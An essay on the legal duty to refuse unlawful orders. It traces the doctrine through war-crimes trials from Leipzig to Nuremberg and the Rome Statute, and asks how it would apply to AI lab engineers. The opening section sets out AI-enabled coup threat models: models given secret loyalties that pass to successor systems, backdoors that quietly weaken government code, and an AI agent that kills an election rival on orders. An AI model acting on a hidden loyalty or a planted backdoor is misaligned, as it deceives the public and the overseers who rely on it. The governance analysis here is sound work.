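# The soldier's legal duty to refuse unlawful orders and the legal position of AI lab employees

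## What is being compared, and which legal ideas does the comparison need?

Military law holds soldiers responsible for crimes they commit on clearly unlawful orders, and lawyers often describe this as a duty to refuse such orders. Staff at AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI systems, are in a different legal position. In the United States, they work under general employment law, contracts that limit what they may say, and a small and changing set of protections for people who report wrongdoing. Some writers on AI governance have begun to compare soldiers and lab staff because they think lab staff could one day face instructions as serious as an unlawful military order.

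Suppose an army officer receives an order to have troops fire on a crowd of unarmed civilians. Suppose also that the chief executive of an AI lab tells an engineer to train the next model to secretly serve the chief executive while appearing to serve everyone else. Both instructions come from someone normally entitled to give them, and neither plan works unless a subordinate complies. The order to fire is plainly criminal, but the instruction to the engineer is harder to classify. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists inserting a hidden loyalty among acts that could help a coup without being technically illegal, though doing the same work knowingly as part of a plot to overthrow a government would very likely be a crime.

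### Why people make the comparison

Illegal seizures of power have always needed other people's help. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and a workforce for money, and that any of these people may refuse. Soldiers often refuse to assist coups, and corporate whistleblowers make misconduct harder to hide. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, two senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the White House.

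This check is weaker than it may sound. According to the same paper, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter therefore needs a modest number of people to help and the rest to do nothing. A human army mostly adds uncertainty, since nobody can be sure beforehand who will obey.

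Advanced AI could remove much of that uncertainty in three ways, according to Davidson and colleagues. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A small group could keep exclusive access to the strongest systems for designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. Or somebody could build systems with a secret loyalty, meaning that they appear to serve an institution but work for someone else.

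The engineer's case falls under this last possibility. A chief executive first has the lab's internal AI systems made loyal. Those systems pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build, which do the same, and eventually the lab sells compromised systems to an unsuspecting government or army. Such a system would flexibly pursue the interests of whoever it is secretly loyal to, even in situations nobody had planned for. This goes further than a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against both, gives the example of a model that recognises from context that it is working on US government software and quietly introduces weaknesses into the code.

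In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that giving a prominent AI system a secret loyalty would take a great deal of technical work and would be very difficult to do without anyone noticing. If so, the engineers who do the work and the colleagues who review it are among the few people able to refuse, and they hold something like the soldiers' veto. On the same argument, they will lose it once AI systems carry out AI research themselves, because a chief executive with sole control of those systems could have them insert the loyalty without any employee knowing. To keep humans able to refuse, the paper proposes separate teams for separate stages of development, more than one reviewer for all code, and legal protection for whistleblowers as a failsafe.

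The argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and, for the most part, that governments and armies already use such systems. It makes no claim about how many people would attempt a coup if they could. More than a year later, *AI Integrity* still called such attacks unlikely at the capability levels of the time, on the grounds that the United States and China were not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and that AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development, but it considered simple backdoors already technically feasible. The engineer's case is still hypothetical, but the law is worth working out now because the period in which a refusal would make a difference may be short.

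Legal scholars have raised a similar worry about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) starts from the fact that subordinates' fear of prosecution restrains the people above them. An AI agent has no such fear, and the paper calls one that is loyal to its user and indifferent to the law an "AI henchman". A longer companion article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), describes a scenario in which a president in 2032 secretly orders military AI agents to kill an election rival, an order that a human soldier would have a duty to disobey. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

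Their remedy is to build the refusal into the machine, and at least one lab has adopted the idea in its own terms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The passage, quoted in the California Law Review piece *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee refusing to break antitrust law.

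Relying on a machine's refusal alone is a problem. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that human subordinates are often expected to question or override illegal orders and to take ultimate responsibility for what they do, whereas most people agree that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot be held accountable in that way. How reliably a machine refuses also depends on its training, which people at the lab do or at least supervise. An instruction to leave the refusal out would therefore go to an employee.

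### The terms of lab employment

Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, so either side may end the employment at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, explains that an employer may fire somebody for poor performance, to cut costs or out of plain dislike, but not for a discriminatory reason or to punish a report of harassment. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank critical of the doctrine, considers the arrangement nearly the opposite of a contract, because it lacks a promise to continue. Unlike a soldier, an engineer employed at will can resign the same afternoon over an instruction she dislikes.

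Other obligations do rest on contract, and some outlast the job. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a contract not to disclose specified information. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, which can include criticism that reveals nothing confidential. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause in 2024, risking nearly $2 million of vested OpenAI equity. The company backed down after press coverage.

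A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law protects it whether or not the employee has signed anything. At an AI lab, the obvious examples are training methods and model weights (the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves). Evidence that a model is dangerous may be very hard to separate from either.

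A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other punishment by an employer for refusing or reporting. Whistleblower laws protect only some reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, its recipient and what the reporter believed. Lab staff have complained most about the subject requirement. Sayidali and colleagues describe an open letter of June 2024 in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

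### Five questions that people run together

The claim that soldiers must refuse unlawful orders, and that engineers should have to do the same, combines several legal questions. A person given a bad instruction might ask whether they must obey, must refuse, may refuse without penalty, or may tell anyone, and whether they would be liable if they complied. The legal answer can differ from one question to the next, even for the same person.

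The question "Must I obey?" is about whether the law compels obedience. The law compels a soldier to obey a lawful order, on pain of criminal punishment. O'Keefe et al. summarise the American rule for people who act on another's behalf in civilian life as a duty to follow only lawful instructions. A contract term in which someone promises to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable. But the absence of a duty to obey still leaves a person free to comply.

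Whether a person must refuse is therefore a separate question. A duty to refuse is a legal obligation not to carry out an instruction, so a person who obeys is liable. For many instructions, there is no legal duty either to obey or to refuse. For example, an engineer whose manager wants a product released after little safety testing can often go ahead without breaking any law, but is also free to quit.

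A right to refuse is legal protection against punishment or dismissal for declining an instruction. A duty to refuse does not always come with this right, and someone who has only the duty can be forced to choose between committing a crime and risking punishment or dismissal. O'Keefe et al. find that American civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, but that its nature and extent are unclear. For private employees, protection depends heavily on where they work. Thomson Reuters counts 42 states with a public policy exception to at-will employment. In general, this exception stops an employer from firing someone for acting in the public interest, and the standard example is refusing to commit a crime. Each state defines public policy in its own way.

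Disclosure is different from refusal, because a person can refuse without telling anyone else. When the two Justice Department officials would not dismiss the prosecutor in 1973, the next in line, Robert Bork, did it that evening. Their refusal mattered because the country heard about it. If an engineer turns down the chief executive's request and then keeps quiet, the work may just go to a more willing colleague, so disclosing a secret project could easily achieve more than refusing to work on it. The officer facing the crowd has less need to disclose anything, since anyone present can see whether the troops fire.

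"Am I liable if I comply?" is a question about an act already done. Someone who had a duty to refuse is usually liable for complying, but not always, since the law may forbid an act and still excuse the person who did it. Soldiers can sometimes claim such an excuse when the order was unlawful but not manifestly so, meaning that its illegality would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary sense and understanding. Civilians generally have no equivalent excuse. O'Keefe et al. state the rule that an agent cannot escape personal liability for unlawful acts by pointing to the person who ordered them.

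The answers below are first approximations for the United States, and most of them have exceptions.

| Question | Soldier | AI lab employee |
|---|---|---|
| Must I obey? | Yes, if the order is lawful; disobedience is an offence. | Not on pain of criminal punishment, but the employer may fire someone who declines lawful work. |
| Must I refuse? | Yes, on the usual account, if the order is clearly unlawful. | Only where carrying out the instruction would itself break the law. |
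| May I refuse safely? | Only if the order really was unlawful; the soldier bears the risk of misjudging it. | Sometimes, if the instruction was illegal and the state protects refusal. |
| May I tell anyone? | Yes, certain officials, such as inspectors general and members of Congress; secrecy rules still apply. | Yes, certain authorities on certain subjects; contracts and trade-secret law restrict much of the rest. |
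| Am I liable if I comply? | Yes, if the order was clearly unlawful. | Yes, if the act was unlawful; the employer's instruction is generally no excuse. |

Soldiers can be punished for refusing a lawful order and for obeying a criminal one. Lab employees face less legal compulsion either to obey or to refuse, and most of the pressure on them comes from their salary, equity and contracts. The soldier's duty to refuse covers only illegal orders, so a reckless but lawful order is still binding. If the instruction to build a hidden loyalty breaks no existing law, applying the military rule unchanged to AI labs would leave the engineer as free to comply as before.

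## What did Nuremberg and later trials decide about obeying orders?

At the start of the twentieth century, a soldier who committed a crime on orders could usually rely on the superior orders defence, the plea that an accused person is not guilty because they were obeying an order. Lassa Oppenheim's 1906 treatise on international law held only the commander responsible. Charles Garraway's essay *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), published on the West Point law blog Articles of War, explains that lawyers then thought of soldiers as tools, so punishing one for following orders would have seemed as ridiculous as punishing a gun. Courts narrowed the defence over the following century, mostly in trials over the killing of people who plainly posed no threat.

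### Two hospital ships

After the First World War, the Allies let Germany try its own suspects. The Reichsgericht, the country's highest criminal court, held 12 trials in Leipzig in 1921 and 1922. Neuner (2014), in *When Justice Is Left to the Losers*, counts 17 accused and ten convictions, with no sentence above five years. Two of the trials concerned attacks on hospital ships and ended in opposite results under the same German statute. That statute made the superior alone responsible for a crime committed on orders, unless the subordinate went beyond the order or knew it aimed at a crime.

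Karl Neumann commanded the submarine that sank the *Dover Castle*, a British hospital ship, in 1917. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Neumann*, the German Admiralty believed that the enemy was using hospital ships for military purposes and had ordered its commanders to sink them. Prosecutors charged Neumann with murdering six men, but the court acquitted him in June 1921 because he had followed an order from his highest superiors that he believed to be binding. That month, a member of the House of Commons asked whether Britain accepted the ruling, and the Attorney-General, Gordon Hewart, replied that acting under orders was a defence in German law but not in English law (Hansard, 1921).

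In 1918, the submarine commander Helmut Patzig torpedoed the Canadian hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*, against Admiralty policy, because he suspected that she was carrying American airmen. He then had his crew fire on the lifeboats. Patzig disappeared before the trial, so the court tried two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt. It accepted that subordinates need not question their orders and can normally assume they are legal. But it made an exception for the rare order that everybody, including the accused, knows to be against the law, and it thought any naval officer would know that he could not kill defenceless people in lifeboats. The court therefore held that Dithmar and Boldt should have refused, convicted them of aiding manslaughter and sentenced each to four years. The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921) reported that the court did not find murder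 because it thought they had fired "on the impulse of the moment".

Both men escaped before serving their full sentences, and in 1928 another panel of the same court, sitting in closed session, quashed the convictions. According to Neuner, Germany also paid them compensation for their time in prison. The court's reasoning has long outlasted the convictions. Neumann had an official Admiralty policy and a legal argument for it, whereas Patzig's officers could see for themselves what they were shooting at.

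### Nuremberg

During the Second World War, Allied committees first leaned towards keeping the defence of obeying orders unless an order was blatantly illegal. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, also saw some room for it. In a June 1945 letter to President Truman, which Jones quotes in an article for the Warfare History Network, Jackson wrote that a conscript on a firing squad should not have to answer for the validity of the sentence he carries out. At the negotiations over the Nuremberg Charter, the Soviet delegate Iona Nikitchenko asked whether it made sense to speak of "major criminals" as carrying out somebody else's orders. The negotiators then settled on Article 8, reproduced in the *Nuremberg Charter excerpts*, under which an order could not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could reduce the sentence if justice required it. The rule was strict partly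 because its drafters had only the most senior people in mind.

The International Military Tribunal applied Article 8 in its 1946 judgment, and claimed that no legal system had ever recognised orders as a defence to killing or torture in breach of the law of war. That was an overstatement, given Neumann's acquittal 25 years earlier. The judges added that the "true test" was whether "moral choice was in fact possible", but did not explain how this fitted with Article 8, under which an order could never lead to an acquittal. Most readers have taken the test to refer to duress, meaning a threat so serious that the person has no real choice. No defendant benefited from it, and the Tribunal sentenced 12 to death, including the generals Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl, who had both pleaded Hitler's orders.

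American military tribunals held further trials in Nuremberg under Control Council Law No. 10, whose rule on orders had almost the same wording as Article 8. One concerned the Einsatzgruppen, mobile SS units that prosecutors held responsible for about a million deaths. The defendants argued that a soldier's first duty is to obey. In the part of the judgment published as the Nuremberg Military Tribunal's *Superior Orders*, the judges answered that a soldier is a "reasoning agent", not a machine, and has to obey only lawful orders that relate to military duty. They pointed out that if soldiers had to obey every order, a sergeant could have his own lieutenant killed by telling a corporal to do it, and the corporal would be blameless.

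The same tribunal limited the defense of duress. The harm a person causes by obeying must not be out of proportion to the harm they avoid, so a soldier could not kill an innocent person to escape a few days' confinement. The judges also tested the claim of helplessness by questioning one defendant, Willi Seibert. His lawyer had cited a Kaiser's saying that a soldier must shoot even his own parents on command. Asked whether he would do it, Seibert took a night to think and said no. When the judges then asked whether he would shoot a Jewish couple while their children begged for their lives, he said he would refuse that order too. The tribunal concluded from his answers that he had had some choice. In April 1948 it convicted all 22 defendants and sentenced 14 of them to death, though after reprieves the Americans executed only four.

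Six months later, another American tribunal decided the High Command case against senior German officers. It too rejected the defence, reasoning that otherwise Hitler would be the only guilty person in Germany. But the judges were more sympathetic to field commanders. They held that soldiers have some right to assume their orders are lawful, that commanders are not lawyers, and that an officer who passes on an order is guilty only if it is criminal on its face or he knows it is criminal. They accepted that countermanding Hitler would have been futile and that resigning was hardly possible in wartime. Even so, they held that an officer could not stand by while his own men carried out an order he knew to be criminal. Fear was an excuse only in the face of immediate physical danger. The tribunal convicted 11 of the 13 defendants and gave them sentences from three years to life.

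Within three years of the Charter, judges who had to apply a rule that orders were no defence were asking, much as the Leipzig court had, whether the accused knew the order was criminal or could hardly have missed it. Garraway finds a similar two-part test in the Hostage case, another of the American trials, and suggests that the blunt wording of Article 8 was adequate for most defendants but risked injustice to a few.

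In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, tried to write down the principles behind the Nuremberg judgment. Under Principle IV, acting on the order of a government or superior does not relieve a person of responsibility under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The Commission left out the Charter's words about reducing the sentence. At the Commission's *47th meeting* (1950), one member argued that the omission settled little, because a later criminal code could still allow lighter sentences or even a complete defence without contradicting the Charter. The Commission sent the principles to the UN General Assembly without a recommendation. States twice failed to agree on a treaty rule about superior orders, at the 1949 conference that produced the Geneva Conventions and at the later one that produced their 1977 Protocols.

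### Kafr Qasim and My Lai

National courts also had to decide how obvious an order's illegality must be, and to whom. On 29 October 1956, shortly before invading the Sinai, Israel declared a curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian border. Border Police had orders to shoot anyone who broke it. Half an hour after the announcement, people in the village of Kafr Qasim were still walking home from their fields, unaware of the curfew. The police killed 49 residents, including women and children, according to Al-Monitor (2016).

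Judge Benjamin Halevy, who presided at the trial, ruled that the order was patently unlawful. Illegality of this kind, he wrote, "must wave like a black flag over the given order". He meant a wrong that anyone with eyes and a conscience would recognise, not one that only a lawyer could find. The trial established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law, according to *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013). In 1958 the court convicted eight men and gave the longest sentence, 17 years, to the battalion commander. Appeals and pardons shortened the sentences, and all eight men were free by 1960. A separate court tried the brigade commander for his part in the order and imposed only a token fine.

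The best-known American case arose from the massacre at My Lai in South Vietnam on 16 March 1968. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of the premeditated murder of at least 22 villagers and of assault with intent to murder a child about two years old. Calley said that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered him to kill everyone there, which Medina denied. The trial judge told the jury of officers that any such order would have been illegal, but that obeying it would still excuse Calley unless he knew it was illegal or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

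On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that this standard was too demanding for the least capable soldiers, and that an order's illegality should have to be obvious even to them. In the lead opinion of the Court of Military Appeals in *United States v. Calley* (1973), Judge Quinn thought the difference could not matter on these facts, because even the most ignorant man in the army would know that he could not kill infants and unarmed people who were offering no resistance. A concurring judge took the objection more seriously but saw no good reason to abandon a standard that military courts had used for so long. Chief Judge Darden dissented because he considered the test too strict for combat, since it allows severe punishment of people who were trained not to question their superiors and of people who lack ordinary understanding.

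Calley's punishment was also reduced. The court-martial sentenced him to hard labour for life in March 1971, and within five months the general who reviewed the case cut this to 20 years (*Calley v. Callaway*, 5th Cir. 1975). The Secretary of the Army later halved that to 10 years, and Calley left confinement in 1974 after serving most of his time under house arrest. In a Gallup poll taken after the verdict, 79 per cent of respondents disapproved of it. Courts have upheld the rule much more firmly than governments and the public have supported punishing the people who broke it.

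### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, finally set out a general international rule on the defence of superior orders. Under Article 33, obeying an order from a military or civilian superior does not relieve a defendant of criminal responsibility unless three conditions are all met: the defendant was legally obliged to obey, the defendant did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

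The person must have had **a legal obligation to obey** the government or superior who gave the order. Soldiers easily meet this condition because military law punishes disobedience. Some police officers and civil servants might meet it too. An employee of a private company normally would not, since disobeying a manager is not an offence. A lawyer could argue that a contractual duty to follow reasonable instructions is a legal obligation, but the argument looks weak because the defence exists for people whom the law threatens with punishment if they disobey.

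The court's only real discussion of the point fits this reading. In 2024 it convicted Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police that the armed group Ansar Dine set up in Timbuktu, and sentenced him to ten years. The judges dismissed his claim of superior orders as unsubstantiated (page 815 of 822), but they treated Article 33 as applicable to orders from a group that was not a state. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German Foreign Office, approves of this in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, because a person inside such a hierarchy faces punishment for disobeying whether or not the court recognises the group's law. An ordinary employer has no comparable power to punish disobedience.

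**The defendant must not have known that the order was unlawful.** This depends on what the defendant actually believed, so an officer who has read a legal memo explaining why an attack is forbidden cannot use the defence, even if nobody else in the unit could have worked out that the attack was unlawful.

**The order must not have been manifestly unlawful.** An honest mistake about the order's legality is not enough if the illegality was obvious. Article 33 declares every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence applies only to war crimes.

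Suppose an officer orders a private to take a family's truck for army transport. The law of war allows armies to requisition some property but treats other seizures as pillage, and the private may not know which this is. He has a legal duty to obey, does not know the order is unlawful, and has no obvious sign that it is, so Article 33 could excuse him. If a contractor's driver took the same truck because her manager told her to, she might be just as unsure of the law, but she has no legal duty to obey her manager, so she would need another defence.

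The Al Hassan judges narrowed the defence further by holding that it covers only people who commit a crime themselves, not those who aid or contribute to one. Langmack objects that the drafting history contains no such limit, and that somebody who arranges supplies from a distant command centre may find it much harder to tell whether the operation is lawful than the soldier who carries it out. Anyone who builds a tool for others to use could face the same difficulty.

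### Should an order ever excuse a crime?

Some lawyers favor an absolute rule, under which orders never excuse a crime, while others favor a manifest illegality rule, under which orders do excuse it unless the illegality was obvious. In the Rome negotiations, supporters of the absolute rule argued that an order to commit an international crime is always unlawful and so binds nobody. Supporters of the manifest illegality rule, led by the United States, replied that armies depend on prompt obedience and that it is unfair to threaten a soldier with punishment both for disobeying and for guessing wrong about the law.

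Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar who wrote a standard book on the subject, was the best-known defender of the absolute rule. He held that obedience is not a defence in itself, but that it can help to prove one, most often that the accused misunderstood the situation or acted under compulsion. The American scholar Mark Osiel, in *Obeying Orders* (1999), criticises the manifest illegality rule because it lets soldiers presume that any order short of an obvious atrocity is lawful, which gives them little reason to think about whether it is. Osiel would excuse a soldier only for a reasonable mistake, so it would matter whether the soldier had time to ask a question or consult a legal adviser.

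*Ordine guidance, ordine coercion* (Vallini, 2026) separates orders that guide from orders that coerce, a distinction that is useful for testing these positions. An ill-informed subordinate who complies because he trusts his superior to know the facts and the law needs a different defence from one who complies out of fear.

Jackson's conscript on the firing squad may not know that the execution is unlawful. If someone forged the death sentence, he is mistaken about the facts, and even Dinstein could acquit him. If he knows every fact but wrongly thinks the law allows the execution, he could well be guilty under the absolute rule, because ordinary criminal law seldom excuses ignorance of the law. The manifest illegality rule would protect him if the order's illegality was not obvious. *Obeying Restraints* (2016) defends the plea of superior orders on roughly this basis, as a specialised defence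 of mistake about the law. Neither rule does much to protect the soldier Darden worried about, who lacks the understanding to recognise an order as unlawful even when everyone else can.

Soldiers who obey out of fear are a harder case, because they may know that the order is criminal. Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting prisoners from Srebrenica in 1995. He said that when he objected, his superiors told him he could hand over his gun and line up with the victims. He could not rely on superior orders under either rule, since the order was plainly illegal and he knew it. He pleaded duress instead. In 1997 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held, by three to two, that duress can reduce a soldier's sentence for killing innocent people but can never fully excuse him. Erdemović was eventually sentenced to five years. Ceccaroni (2026) describes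 this approach as more rigorous than that of some earlier courts. The Rome Statute is now more lenient, with a separate duress defence for someone who acts reasonably to avoid a threat of imminent death or serious injury and does not intend to cause a greater harm than the one threatened.

The choice between the two rules therefore affects fewer cases than the intense debate suggests. Garraway doubts that any case decided under the strict Nuremberg wording would have come out differently under Article 33. The manifest illegality rule is better for a junior soldier facing an unclear order, because the law compels him to act and gives him little chance to find out whether he should. That reason is much weaker for a person who can resign, ask a lawyer or take a week to think.

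### What the defendants were guilty of

Prosecutors charged Neumann and Calley with murder, and the court in Leipzig convicted Dithmar and Boldt of aiding manslaughter. Obedience was not itself the crime in any of these cases. In each trial, the prosecution first had to show that the accused had committed a crime, the accused then claimed to have acted on orders, and the court decided whether to accept that defense. If the act is not a crime, the accused needs no excuse, however improper the order was. A soldier who repaints a colonel's private house on the colonel's orders may be following an unlawful order, but under these precedents he is not guilty of anything.

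The Leipzig judges said that the two officers should have refused, so we can speak of a duty to refuse, though it comes from the law against the underlying killing. The High Command judgment goes somewhat further by holding officers responsible for doing nothing, but only because they had authority over the men who carried out the orders. None of the judgments requires an ordinary subordinate to report a superior or to stop colleagues from obeying. The Nuremberg Military Tribunal in the Einsatzgruppen case added some protection for those who refuse, noting that under the American Articles of War, disobedience was punishable only if the command was lawful.

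Under these precedents, an AI lab engineer would therefore face a stricter rule than a soldier in one respect, because she normally could not use her employer's orders as a defense, even if the illegality was hard to spot. But the precedents would not make a hidden loyalty a crime if existing law allows it.

Courts were already applying the rule to civilian staff in 1945, before the trials of the German industrialists. That October, an American military commission tried seven workers from a small sanatorium in Hadamar, Germany, where staff had killed more than 400 Polish and Soviet nationals by injecting them with poison. The defendants pleaded superior orders, coercion and the supposed legality of the killings under German law. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1947), the American commission rejected all of these pleas. It sentenced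 three of the defendants to death and the other four to long prison terms.

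## Were company employees held responsible for work their employers ordered?

The Hadamar staff worked in the building where the killings took place, but company employees are usually further from a crime because they make or sell something that other people use to commit it. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a pest-control firm over murders at Auschwitz, hundreds of miles away.

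### The Zyklon B trial

The firm, Tesch and Stabenow, dealt in Zyklon B, a prussic acid gas that the German army and the SS used to kill lice. Bruno Tesch, who co-founded the firm in 1924 and became its sole owner in 1942, swore that it had the exclusive right to supply the gas east of the River Elbe. The firm took orders, and the manufacturer shipped the gas directly to customers. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), prosecutors charged Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, with supplying gas for the killing of Allied nationals "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used".

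Since the gas had a legitimate use, the case depended on what the men knew. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in autumn 1942 he found a travel report in the firm's files. In it, Tesch described a meeting at which army leaders complained that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic. Tesch had suggested gassing people in an enclosed space, as one does with vermin, and had offered to train the SS. Sehm wrote this down and took the note home, but burnt it the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer remembered that in about June 1942 Tesch told her about the gassing of human beings and seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it.

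His lawyer also argued that even a supplier who knew would be innocent, because supplying a product with lawful uses was not a war crime. Weinbacher's lawyer said that killing a million people took so little gas compared with delousing that nobody would have noticed it in the sales figures.

The judge advocate, a lawyer who advised the three officers on the court, told them they had to be sure that Allied nationals had died from Zyklon B, that this firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. There was no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew. But he ran the firm whenever Tesch was travelling, for as many as 200 days a year, and he earned a commission on profits. The prosecution asked the court to infer that someone in his position must have noticed the deliveries to Auschwitz, which it put at nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

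In Drosihn's case, the judge advocate also asked whether he could have influenced or prevented the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, he could not be guilty, whatever he knew about how the SS used it. Drosihn was a zoologist on a fairly small salary who checked delousing chambers, some of them in concentration camps, and had no part in sales. He testified that he had once told Tesch about seeing things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity.

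The court acquitted Drosihn and convicted the other two. Asking for mercy, Tesch's lawyer said the SS would have managed without Tesch, and Weinbacher's said the SS would have handed Weinbacher to the Gestapo if he had refused. The British hanged both men. Because the court gave no reasons, we cannot tell whether it acquitted Drosihn because he lacked influence or because the prosecution had failed to prove that he knew about the gassing. Weinbacher's conviction should worry any deputy, since it rested on what a person in his job must have known. Nobody prosecuted Sehm or the registry clerk Erna Biagini, as Weinbacher's lawyer complained, although both were said to have known about the gassing.

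### Flick, IG Farben and Krupp

American tribunals in Nuremberg then tried the heads of Friedrich Flick's coal and steel group, the chemical company IG Farben and the arms maker Krupp. Prosecutors relied on Control Council Law No. 10, which covered anyone who ordered or abetted a crime or took "a consenting part" in it. The most serious convictions were for using deported civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates as slave labour in the companies' plants.

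| Trial | Main charges | Tried | Convicted | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flick, 1947 | Slave labour, plunder, forced purchase of Jewish property, support for or membership of the SS | 6 | 3 | 2½ to 7 years |
| IG Farben, 1947–48 | Aggressive war, plunder, slave labour and mass murder, SS membership | 23 | 13 | 1½ to 8 years |
| Krupp, 1947–48 | Aggressive war, plunder, slave labour | 12 | 11 | Nearly 3 to 12 years |

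Flick and his colleagues argued that international law did not concern private businessmen. The tribunal disagreed. According to the report of the United Nations War Crimes Commission, it said a private offender's guilt differed from an official's "only in magnitude, not in quality". The judges in the Krupp case took the same view.

Making weapons for an aggressor was treated differently, and the Krupp and IG Farben tribunals acquitted every defendant of crimes against peace. According to a separate opinion in the Krupp case, in the records of the Nuremberg Military Tribunal, the judges wanted to limit this crime to people who had personally played a substantial part in planning or waging aggressive war. To convict someone who had helped arm the country, the prosecution also had to show that they knew the government would use its military power for aggressive war.

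### Fear of punishment

The main defence to charges of using slave labour was necessity. The managers said that the government set their production quotas and assigned them forced workers to meet those quotas, and that they could be sent to a concentration camp or killed for refusing either. Two of the tribunals took their definition of necessity from the same American textbook, *Wharton's Criminal Law*, but reached very different results. Under that definition, a person may plead necessity if the act avoided a serious and irreparable evil, there was no other adequate way to avoid it, and the harm done was not disproportionate to the harm avoided.

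The Flick tribunal accepted the plea for four of the six defendants because the secret police were always ready to punish anyone who obstructed production. It rejected the plea for Flick and Bernard Weiss because nobody had forced them to act as they did. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger quota of freight cars than the government required and had helped to obtain Russian prisoners to build them. Otto Steinbrinck, one of the four whose plea succeeded, still went to prison for belonging to the SS and giving it money.

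The Nuremberg Military Tribunal in the IG Farben case turned this reasoning into a general rule. It held that an order excuses a person only if it removes his moral choice, a phrase from the main Nuremberg judgment. The plea fails for anyone who helped to bring the order about, did more than it required or acted on his own initiative. The tribunal convicted five managers of using slave labour. Judge Paul Hebert dissented because he thought the company had cooperated willingly as a matter of policy, since it had no other source of workers.

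The Krupp judges were much less forgiving. They accepted the defendant's own honest belief as the test of the danger, but they also required the threat to have overpowered his will. *The Krupp Trial* reports that they found an "ardent desire" for forced labour at the firm, so its managers had not been made to act against their wishes. The judges thought that if the defendants had refused, Alfried Krupp would in all likelihood have lost his plant and the others their jobs. Even if they had been sent to a concentration camp, the judges added, the defendants would have been no worse off than the people they were exposing to starvation and air raids every day.

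The Krupp judgment is more convincing about the consequences of refusing, but like the other two, it emphasizes willingness. All three tribunals were hardest on managers who had sought out the work. The weakness of the Flick approach is that a manager could accept every prisoner the government sent him and go free so long as he never asked for more, though the prisoners were no better off. For an AI lab employee, losing a salary or unvested equity would not come close to establishing necessity as a defense to a serious crime under any of these judgments.

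A manager who resigned could still be convicted for what he had done before leaving. Ewald Loeser left Krupp's board in 1943 after a disagreement over policy. The presiding judge, Hu Anderson, was convinced that Loeser had belonged to the anti-Hitler underground since before the war. The Gestapo arrested Loeser after the plot of July 1944. Anderson wrote that he would have voted to acquit Loeser if guilt were a matter of discretion. Because it was not, he concurred in the conviction, though he thought the time Loeser had already spent in custody was punishment enough. The majority sentenced Loeser to seven years.

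The tribunal sentenced Alfried Krupp to 12 years in prison and ordered the forfeiture of all his property. According to the newsreel *Krupp's Millions*, the American High Commissioner later revoked the forfeiture and Krupp served six years.

### Did junior staff escape?

The tribunals mostly based liability on what defendants knew and how much influence they had. The Flick tribunal convicted Flick of plunder for holding on to a French steelworks at Rombach, but acquitted three subordinates who had given him information and advice. The judges said that the three were salaried employees with no capital in the business, and said of Flick that "the decisions were his". The IG Farben tribunal applied similar reasoning to three directors who sat on the board of Degesch, the company that controlled production of Zyklon B. It acquitted them of complicity in the gassings because the evidence did not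 show that they had real influence over Degesch's management or knew what the SS was doing with the gas. A senior title was not enough for a conviction either. The Krupp judges insisted that guilt must be personal, and they acquitted one of the 12 accused, Karl Pfirsch, for lack of evidence.

These acquittals are weaker evidence about junior staff than they seem, because prosecutors hardly ever charged any. Lindner notes in *A History of the I. G. Farben Trial* that the Americans tried two owners and a selection of top managers. No tribunal had to decide whether a draughtsman or a chemist at one of these companies was guilty. Some engineers did go to prison, however, and their cases suggest that an employee could have influence without holding a high position.

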